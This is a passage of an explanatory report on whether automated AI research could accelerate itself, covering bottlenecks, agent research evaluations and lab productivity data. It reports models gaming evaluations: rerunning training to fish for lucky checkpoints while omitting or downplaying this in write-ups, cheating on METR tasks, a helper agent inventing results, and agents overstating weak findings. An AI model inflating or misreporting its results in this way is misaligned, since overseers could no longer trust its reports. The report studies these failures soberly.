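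The most important missing number is how much more research a laboratory gets done when it switches to a slightly better model. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to measure this with a randomised trial, and to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. They found no public figures for the last of these.

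## Would hard tasks, compute, data or time stop the loop?

An automated laboratory would still need chips for its experiments, data to learn from and time for both, and it might need people for the tasks AI can't do. A shortage of any of these could weaken the loop even if the returns to research effort are high, but there is no good evidence yet that any shortage would stop it. A shortage of compute for experiments is the most serious candidate, but the main attempt to measure its effect produced opposite results depending on what counts as an experiment.

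### Tasks that AI can't do

The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. Tadepalli's model of AI research includes all three factors, and the third depends on σ, which measures how easily tasks can replace each other.

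Suppose AI labour were unlimited and free. A laboratory would then move all its researchers to the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks, each of the others gets twice as many people. When tasks can't replace each other at all (σ = 0), research output can therefore only double, however much AI labour there is. When they partly can, extra AI work makes up for some of the shortage. If people working alone produce an output of *L*, and *h* is the share of tasks that only people can do, the limit is

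$$\text{maximum output} = \frac{L}{h^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's value, the exponent is about 2.56. Automating half the tasks then raises the limit about sixfold, and automating 90% raises it about 370-fold. If σ is zero, automating 90% raises the limit only tenfold.

Laboratories won't have unlimited AI labour, though, and output also can't exceed the total supply of labour, human and AI together. Tadepalli's equations give these increases over people working alone:

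| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to human labour | AI labour 100 times human labour | Unlimited AI labour | Unlimited AI labour, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 5.5× | 5.9× | 2× |
| 90% | 2× | 68× | about 370× | 10× |
| 99% | 2× | 101× | about 134,000× | 100× |

In the first row, more AI labour soon stops helping, and in the first column, automating more tasks doesn't help at all. So acceleration can sustain itself only if AI both does more tasks and does them more cheaply.

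### Is AI improving fast enough on both?

As with *r*, Tadepalli measures each kind of progress against the growth in research effort. Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles, on a fixed stock of chips, each time cumulative research effort doubles. Doing the same task better at the same cost also counts as efficiency. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

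Capability returns are the number of times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its METR time horizon. He uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much research work is longer than that, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. These figures give capability returns of 3.45, which is above 1.

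Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Efficiency returns were above 1 in 56% of the simulations and capability returns were above 1 in 85%, but both were above 1 in only 49%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose.

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and all the other inputs together for 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. He gives the most weight to an estimate that software cuts the cost of running a model with a given score on a science test by a factor of 3.2 each year. That estimate comes from a few open models over a short period. Another of his four sources, based on the work of Gundlach and colleagues,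 counts only training improvements that don't depend on scale, which come to about 9% a year. Used alone, it would put efficiency returns at about 0.1. This figure may not apply because it concerns training costs rather than running costs, but an average of such different numbers isn't a reliable guide to whether the true value is above or below 1.

The capability estimate is less certain than it looks. Only 15 of the tasks behind it took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, unlike deciding which research programme deserves a year's work. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61 from a model of the wider economy. If tasks couldn't replace each other at all, capability returns would drop to about 1.35.

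The model could also be too pessimistic, because it never reaches full automation and treats AI whose research judgement is better than any person's only as more efficient labour. But it leaves out experimental compute.

### Enough chips for experiments

AI companies spend far more of their computing budgets on research and development work than on training the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The estimated shares for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share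 of the spending.

The figures are rough. Epoch AI says the OpenAI total, about $5 billion, relies on investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of the year. A stock-market filing by Anthropic suggests that research still takes most of its compute. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Downing reports an estimate that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes that the public should be able to track how laboratories divide their compute.

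This spending shows that companies value experiments, but not what would happen if the number of researchers rose a thousandfold while the chips stayed the same. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out using data on the past choices of four companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023.

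They looked at how much more research compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages. This gives the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. If it is above 1, plenty of researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits how fast research can progress.

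Whitfill and Wu first treated compute itself as the input and got 2.58, meaning that when compute became 1% cheaper relative to staff, companies used about 2.6% more of it per employee. They then treated the input as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, because a result from a tiny model may not hold for a huge one. This gave −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

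Both calculations start from the fact that companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute rather than people. Compute was getting much cheaper, so this shift looks like a decision to use it in place of people. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies that spent a larger share of their budgets on these experiments even as the price rose probably couldn't do without them.

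An explosion is plausible on the first calculation, as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. On the second, it would require each discovery to make the next one easier, and in that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Better algorithms wouldn't solve the problem, because they let a company train a better model on the same chips but don't let the company run more full-size experiments.

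The second estimate is very weak, however. The researchers' only figure for research compute came from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of near-full-size experiments never changed. The first estimate uses somewhat better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably call the findings inconclusive.

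Gundlach and colleagues' work on the transformer suggests that small experiments are useful but incomplete. A small test would have correctly shown that the transformer was better than the older design, but would have greatly underestimated the saving at large scale. An idea that helps only at large scale could fail a small test.

AI researchers might overcome the shortage by learning more from small tests. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size were reliable, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. But the AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests to sustain an acceleration, because after a single improvement the number of experiments would rise once and then stop growing. Chan and colleagues add that they might also find ways to run the same experiments with less compute, or find improvements that need no experiments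 at all.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories test whether compute is the bottleneck by giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, perhaps using AI labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, compute is already the bottleneck.

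### When the text runs out

Pretraining depends on human-written text, which people produce at a limited rate. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers also train models on examples of experts at work, but experts may struggle to produce useful examples for a system that already outperforms them.

One way around this is to learn more from the same text. A training method that teaches a model the same thing with half as many words is much like doubling the supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has been of this kind, in which case data may never become a bottleneck.

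Another is synthetic data, which AI systems produce. It works best for tasks whose answers can be checked. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard programming problem and three pass the tests. The developer has three correct solutions that no person had to write, and after training on them the model can attempt harder problems. But the failed attempts also use compute, so this method partly replaces a shortage of data with a shortage of compute.

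Much of AI research suits this approach, because an agent can change some training code, run it and see whether the model learns faster. But some ideas take far fewer resources to test than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making finished models run efficiently than with designing new kinds of network, which take more resources to test.

In fields such as biology, the feedback may have to come from real experiments, which are slower, noisier and more expensive. A model can generate a million guesses about how a cell will respond to a drug, but someone has to check them to learn anything new about the cell. A lack of data is therefore more likely to limit what AI becomes good at than to stop it improving its own algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues also find this outcome plausible.

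### Work that can't be hurried

Some steps take a long time no matter how many researchers work on them. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days. If every new model needed a three-month run that could start only after the previous run finished, there could be at most four generations a year.

That would seriously constrain the accelerating example, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months. From the third doubling onwards, software quality doubles in less than three months, and the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. Most of those gains would have to come from changes that don't require training a new model from scratch.

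Repeated post-training is one such change. More efficient training would also let developers reach a given level of capability sooner, unless they used the efficiency to train a better model instead. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow processes would limit progress, and it isn't clear how far these workarounds can go. A minimum generation time would still allow very fast progress.

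A related limit is how much research can happen at the same time. Jones's law accounts for duplicated work, but it sets no maximum speed for progress as researchers are added. For example, if 100 times as much effort makes research 30 times faster, as in the earlier estimate, a million times as much effort would complete a decade of research in about three hours.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this sort of extrapolation implausible. He imagines a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably several times over.

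Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. The ceiling is raised by "parallelization technology", which is anything that helps researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as software for running teams of AI agents. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, the usual equations still hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology advances, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation can speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

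Part of the ceiling comes from experiments in which each step depends on the result of the previous one, as in a training run. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but they don't speed up the steps within each experiment, as faster chips would. The rest of the ceiling comes from coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they try different things, learn from each other's results and combine those results.

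Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together, because copies of the same AI should be easier to coordinate than people. But copies of one model also tend to share blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

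Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, and that a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than this ceiling has. But if he is right about the ceiling, an *r* above 1 is not enough to predict an explosion, and hardly anyone has studied how fast the ceiling rises. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, for a fixed period. Researchers could then see how many agents it takes before the extra ones mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that number rises with better coordination tools.

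## How much AI research can AI systems do on their own?

AI systems can now do most of the engineering in an AI research project on their own, and they often beat people at raising a score that a program can check. They are much worse at choosing a research direction, recognising that it has failed and finding a better one. Two tests published in 2026 resembled real research more closely than the usual benchmarks do, and AI systems failed both.

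### Reinventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI called InnovationEval. Epoch AI asked two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to come up with something as good as a recent invention they had never seen. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each of the two models had 3,000 hours on a GPU, the type of chip used for AI, and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. They had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

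Neither method came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of it, but made training much slower. After Epoch AI adjusted for the slowdown and left out gains that shouldn't count, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they ran out of progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true score. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model), but mentioned them only in passing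 in its write-up. Sol's write-up left them out. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a person has to check everything, which uses up some of the time the AI saves. In a loop without people, a false result like this could go straight into the next model.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably read the SDPO paper during training. Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. The models were therefore held back both by a lack of ideas and by difficulty making a known idea work.

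The test covers only one invention, and SDPO is a hard one to match because people published it after it worked, while many human ideas don't work. Owen and Bye compare the models with a finished paper, not with researchers who had the same 3,000 hours and starting point. The models fell well short of a good published result, but the test doesn't show how they compare with a typical researcher.

### Two papers, two rejections

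In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. One paper was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for GPUs, and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as if they were reviewing for the conference.

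They rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's collaborators had estimated the chance of a "weak accept" or better at a median of 30%.

The same collaborators underestimated the agents' engineering ability. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about it expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Instead, the agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the agent found and fixed the fault. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

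The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and the original authors recognised some of their own early approaches among them. But the agents tested these ideas on small datasets, often synthetic or hand-picked, and dropped them as soon as a test failed. The agent working on table data went through six approaches in fourteen hours. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline but never tried a different solution. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work, a conclusion the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap" from a few failed tests. The other agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but stopped after five. Each agent spent less than half of its model-usage budget.

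Each agent could send drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds, that reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have reconsidered the whole approach. This was partly because the AI reviews listed fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, whereas the human experts knew which flaws were fatal. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents gave its reviews too much weight.

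Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to cheat. The agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent caught it each time. Although the agents recorded their experiments honestly, their finished papers presented weak negative results as substantial findings and drew conclusions that went far beyond the experiments.

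To check whether the agent software had caused the failures, the team repeated the table-data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software. Sol improved on the earlier run by finding a real dataset to work with, but nearly all the same failures appeared. It also mismanaged its budget in a new way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left.

Two questions are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The original authors had months for their research, but more time would probably not have helped the agents much, because they left so much of their budget unspent. The team couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic limits that model's abilities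 in frontier AI research. The limit may also have contributed to the model's poor result in Epoch AI's test.

### Papers that passed review

Other automated systems have had papers accepted. Kirgis and colleagues describe the AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote them up. In 2025, its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a major AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it as they had agreed in advance. The same year, a leading conference on language research accepted a paper by a system called Zochi, although people helped prepare the manuscript and reply to the reviewers.

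These successes are real, but they are weak evidence of how reliable the systems are. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and roughly half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. If each paper had a 20% chance of acceptance, submitting ten would give an 89% chance of at least one success.

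Trehan and Chopra (2026) did report their failures in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. They tried four times to produce a machine-learning paper with a chain of six AI agents. Three attempts failed while the agents were building or evaluating the project, and the fourth led to a paper at an experimental conference that required AI systems to be the lead authors. The recurring problems they list resemble those from the shadow evaluations. The agents fell back on familiar choices from their training data, drifted from the plan when it became hard to carry out, and lost track of earlier work.

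### When a program can keep score

AI agents do much better when they only have to improve a numerical score. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, combines a language model with an evolutionary search. The model proposes changes to a piece of code, a program scores each version, and the search continues from the promising ones. Its developers reported improvements on mathematical and computing tasks. Faster code can in turn help AI development by lowering computing costs.

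In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a simple loop in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model. The agent has one measure to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment (Fortune, 2026). Critics replied that AI companies have used similar loops for years under the name AutoML. That is a fair point about the loop, but the agent now edits research code that people used to edit themselves.

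A group of AI agents also did better than people had in a limited comparison of this kind, according to Kirgis and colleagues. The group, Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher from April 2026, looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

The company Prime Intellect ran a larger trial with NanoGPT, the model in METR's experiment on diminishing returns. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models made 153 attempts to improve the optimiser, the part of the training code that adjusts the weights. Some attempts lasted eight days, and each had eight high-end GPUs. Agents exceeded the human baseline, whereas METR's single agent soon ran out of improvements.

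Scores on such tasks are rising quickly. PostTrainBench, a benchmark from 2026, gives agents a fixed time to post-train small language models so that they answer questions better. Import AI's *LLMs training other LLMs* reports that the score rose from 9.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% with Claude Opus 4.6, released about six months later. GPT-5.5 managed its time badly on this benchmark, as agents did in the shadow evaluations, and someone had to tell it to continue each time it stopped early.

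GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal benchmark for self-improvement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. OpenAI still placed the GPT-5.6 models below the "High" threshold for self-improvement in its safety rules.

METR (2026) reached a similar verdict on a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It considered the model "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because it performed strongly in a version of the NanoGPT contest with a limited budget. But METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Some of the evidence came from Anthropic, which also had the chance to edit METR's summary before publication.

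### From half a minute to a working week

RE-Bench, released in 2024, was one of the first serious comparisons between AI agents and human experts. Agents and people attempt its seven research-engineering problems in machine learning under time limits. METR later used some of these tasks to measure its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The horizon has since grown greatly. The figures up to early 2026 come from Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), and the latest from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information.

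| Period | Model | Approximate time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | A working week |

The latest doubling time is about 3.6 months (110 days), or a tenfold increase each year. In January, METR (2026) had estimated about 196 days for the whole record and 131 days since 2023, or 3.6-fold and sevenfold increases a year. Growth has clearly sped up since the early years, but the drop from 131 days to about 110 is less certain because METR's November update also changed the tasks.

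The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon might really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. If all the horizons are wrong by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. At the present pace, an error of that size changes the date on which a model reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

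It is harder to say what a horizon of a week means for research. The people METR timed were more like new contractors than staff who already know a project, so experienced employees might do the same work much faster. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at around a third of tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Models can also cheat to pass automatic tests. METR (2026) couldn't get a robust horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because it cheated on some tasks.

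### Why judgement lags behind engineering

In its November update, METR tried to test the models' judgement directly. Newsroom America reports that the models failed to design a useful evaluation and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI found a similar gap in its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models some of Epoch's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested the newest models from both companies and four others, and none met the standard for an employee.

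The usual explanation is that engineering consists largely of tasks whose results can be checked automatically, so AI systems can be trained on them with reinforcement learning. Nobody can automatically grade the choice of a research direction, since it may take months to find out whether the choice was good, and even then experts may disagree.

I think this explanation is right but incomplete, because Epoch AI's InnovationEval doesn't fit it neatly. The agents in that test had a clear score to improve and still failed. Their experiments took a lot of resources, and random variation made it hard to tell a small improvement from luck. They also needed a new idea, whereas a search like AlphaEvolve's can build up a large gain from small changes. So a task needs a result that can be measured not just once but many times with the resources available, and precisely enough to show which changes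 helped.

A new project, OpenRSI, may show how much the amount of computing power matters. In its sample tasks, agents try to improve real methods of model development, and a single run can use up to about 20,000 GPU-hours, nearly seven times the limit in Epoch AI's test. OpenRSI still scores agents with fixed checks, so it won't test whether they can choose a worthwhile research question.

Developers might be able to automate the grading of research judgement. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations spotted many of the serious flaws, even though the agents couldn't fix them. If such reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, and research judgement might improve as quickly as coding has. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would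 have looked just as accurate. To test whether the AI reviewers can tell the difference, researchers would have to show them strong papers as well. The models' poor marks on philosophical arguments are a reason for doubt, though machine-learning experiments may be easier to judge.

### From test scores to the strength of the loop

An AI system can speed up research without completing a project alone. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) explains that AI systems at some companies already propose and test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. This arrangement avoids many of the failures in the shadow evaluations. For example, a researcher could have told the table-data agent after fourteen hours that its tests were too weak and had it continue. The feedback loop could therefore become much stronger before any agent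 passes an evaluation of this kind.

An AI agent can score well on research benchmarks and still contribute little to a self-improvement loop. It may find a faster way to train NanoGPT that gives no benefit in a model thousands of times larger, or speed up work that wasn't limiting the laboratory's progress. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research, in six categories, and rated how far current AI automates each one. Most benchmarks cover only a few such tasks, usually the easiest to score.

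METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small version of the randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues wanted from the companies. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

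That is a large gain from changing only the model, but it comes from a pilot with one task. Making a script run faster is also engineering with a clear score, the kind of work AI does best. A similar trial in which participants also had to choose what to investigate would be much better evidence about the whole loop.

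## Is AI progress already speeding up inside the companies?

AI progress has probably sped up at Anthropic, and AI is probably the main cause. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. The estimate applies only to tasks with clear goals, and the public evidence can't show whether the pace will keep rising. OpenAI described a similar change in its researchers' work in September but didn't estimate how much faster its models were improving.

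### What the companies count

In January 2026 Anthropic said that AI was writing between 70% and 90% of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). In June it put the figure for May at more than 80%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the June one covers only lines that engineers had merged into the main codebase and that company records could trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

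Anthropic also counts how much code each person produces, because AI could write most of a company's code without making anyone faster if engineers spent the time they saved checking it. Output per person stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

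Some of its other measures are closer to research. With each new model, Anthropic asks Claude to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. The results depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so they show how Claude has improved but not how much faster a real training run would be.

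Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement on 129 moments it had picked because one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction. Each model saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the proposal with what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Claude's judgement is improving, but these results don't show that it is better than a researcher's.

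OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and one in ten was using more than $7,000.

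An hour of an agent's time isn't necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's, so these figures mainly show how much AI the company uses. The number of experiments per active experimenter, which reached a record in August, is better evidence of faster research. However, OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. Researchers also ask each other for technical help less often, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions.

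People still decide most of the direction of the work at OpenAI. High-level planning is a tiny fraction of what the agents write. Over six months, when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those successes needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects its overall progress to speed up less than its output of code and experiments, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time.

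### From more code to faster research

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much research Anthropic gets from eight times as much code. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps them with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, a researcher's output is then

$$\text{output} = \sqrt{\text{code} \times \text{other work}}$$

If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times.

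The model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking, reading and writing. Nobody knows how far it can, but Kwa found that this hardly matters once we know that code output rose eightfold. The table shows what would have to be true in three cases:

| Can code make up for other work? | How much faster AI makes coding | Share of time researchers now spend coding | Rise in researcher output |
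|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| Partly | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| Almost completely | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

If code can hardly replace other work, researchers have little use for more of it and spend their time on other tasks. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would also have freed a lot of time for those other tasks. If code can replace almost any other work, researchers spend nearly all their time on coding, and a much smaller speed-up would explain the eightfold increase.

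AI probably helps more with routine code than with the code that matters most. Allowing for this reduces Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. The estimate falls further if AI uses more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. If AI inflates Anthropic's code by the same factor, its researchers produce only about twice as much as before. They may also be writing more code of little value. Kwa's colleagues now build web pages and diagrams for their projects that they would never have made by hand. Kwa's best guess is still that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, although some colleagues at METR disagree.

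When researchers become more productive, research speeds up by a smaller factor, because it also needs compute. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which the speed of research is proportional to researcher productivity to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. With no extra compute, a 2.83-fold gain in productivity makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take a 3.5-fold gain. This may explain why Anthropic reported in April that AI was still "well short" of doubling the company's pace of progress, just after its staff had reported much larger gains.

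In a March poll, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams compared their output with Mythos Preview to their output without any AI, and the median answer was a fourfold gain. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They were slower partly because, unlike Anthropic's staff, they were new to AI tools, and the tools have improved greatly since. But METR can't easily repeat the trial because developers have become so unwilling to work without AI.

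The wording of the question also matters. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) said that AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. That gap makes sense if people use AI for many tasks of little value. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks Anthropic to publish the exact question in its poll and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, for its small sample and the way it framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in that survey as a "no".

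### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's November assessment avoids many of these problems because it measures how quickly the models improved, not how busy or productive people felt. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of the companies' models.

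According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people examined Anthropic's records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that they could see scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models themselves.

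The unreleased models matter because a company can use a model in its research long before customers see it, or without ever selling it. METR dated such models from the day that most of Anthropic's employees could use them. It measured capability with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| What METR compared | Pace relative to the earlier period |
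|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| The same question with other choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× wouldn't be surprising |

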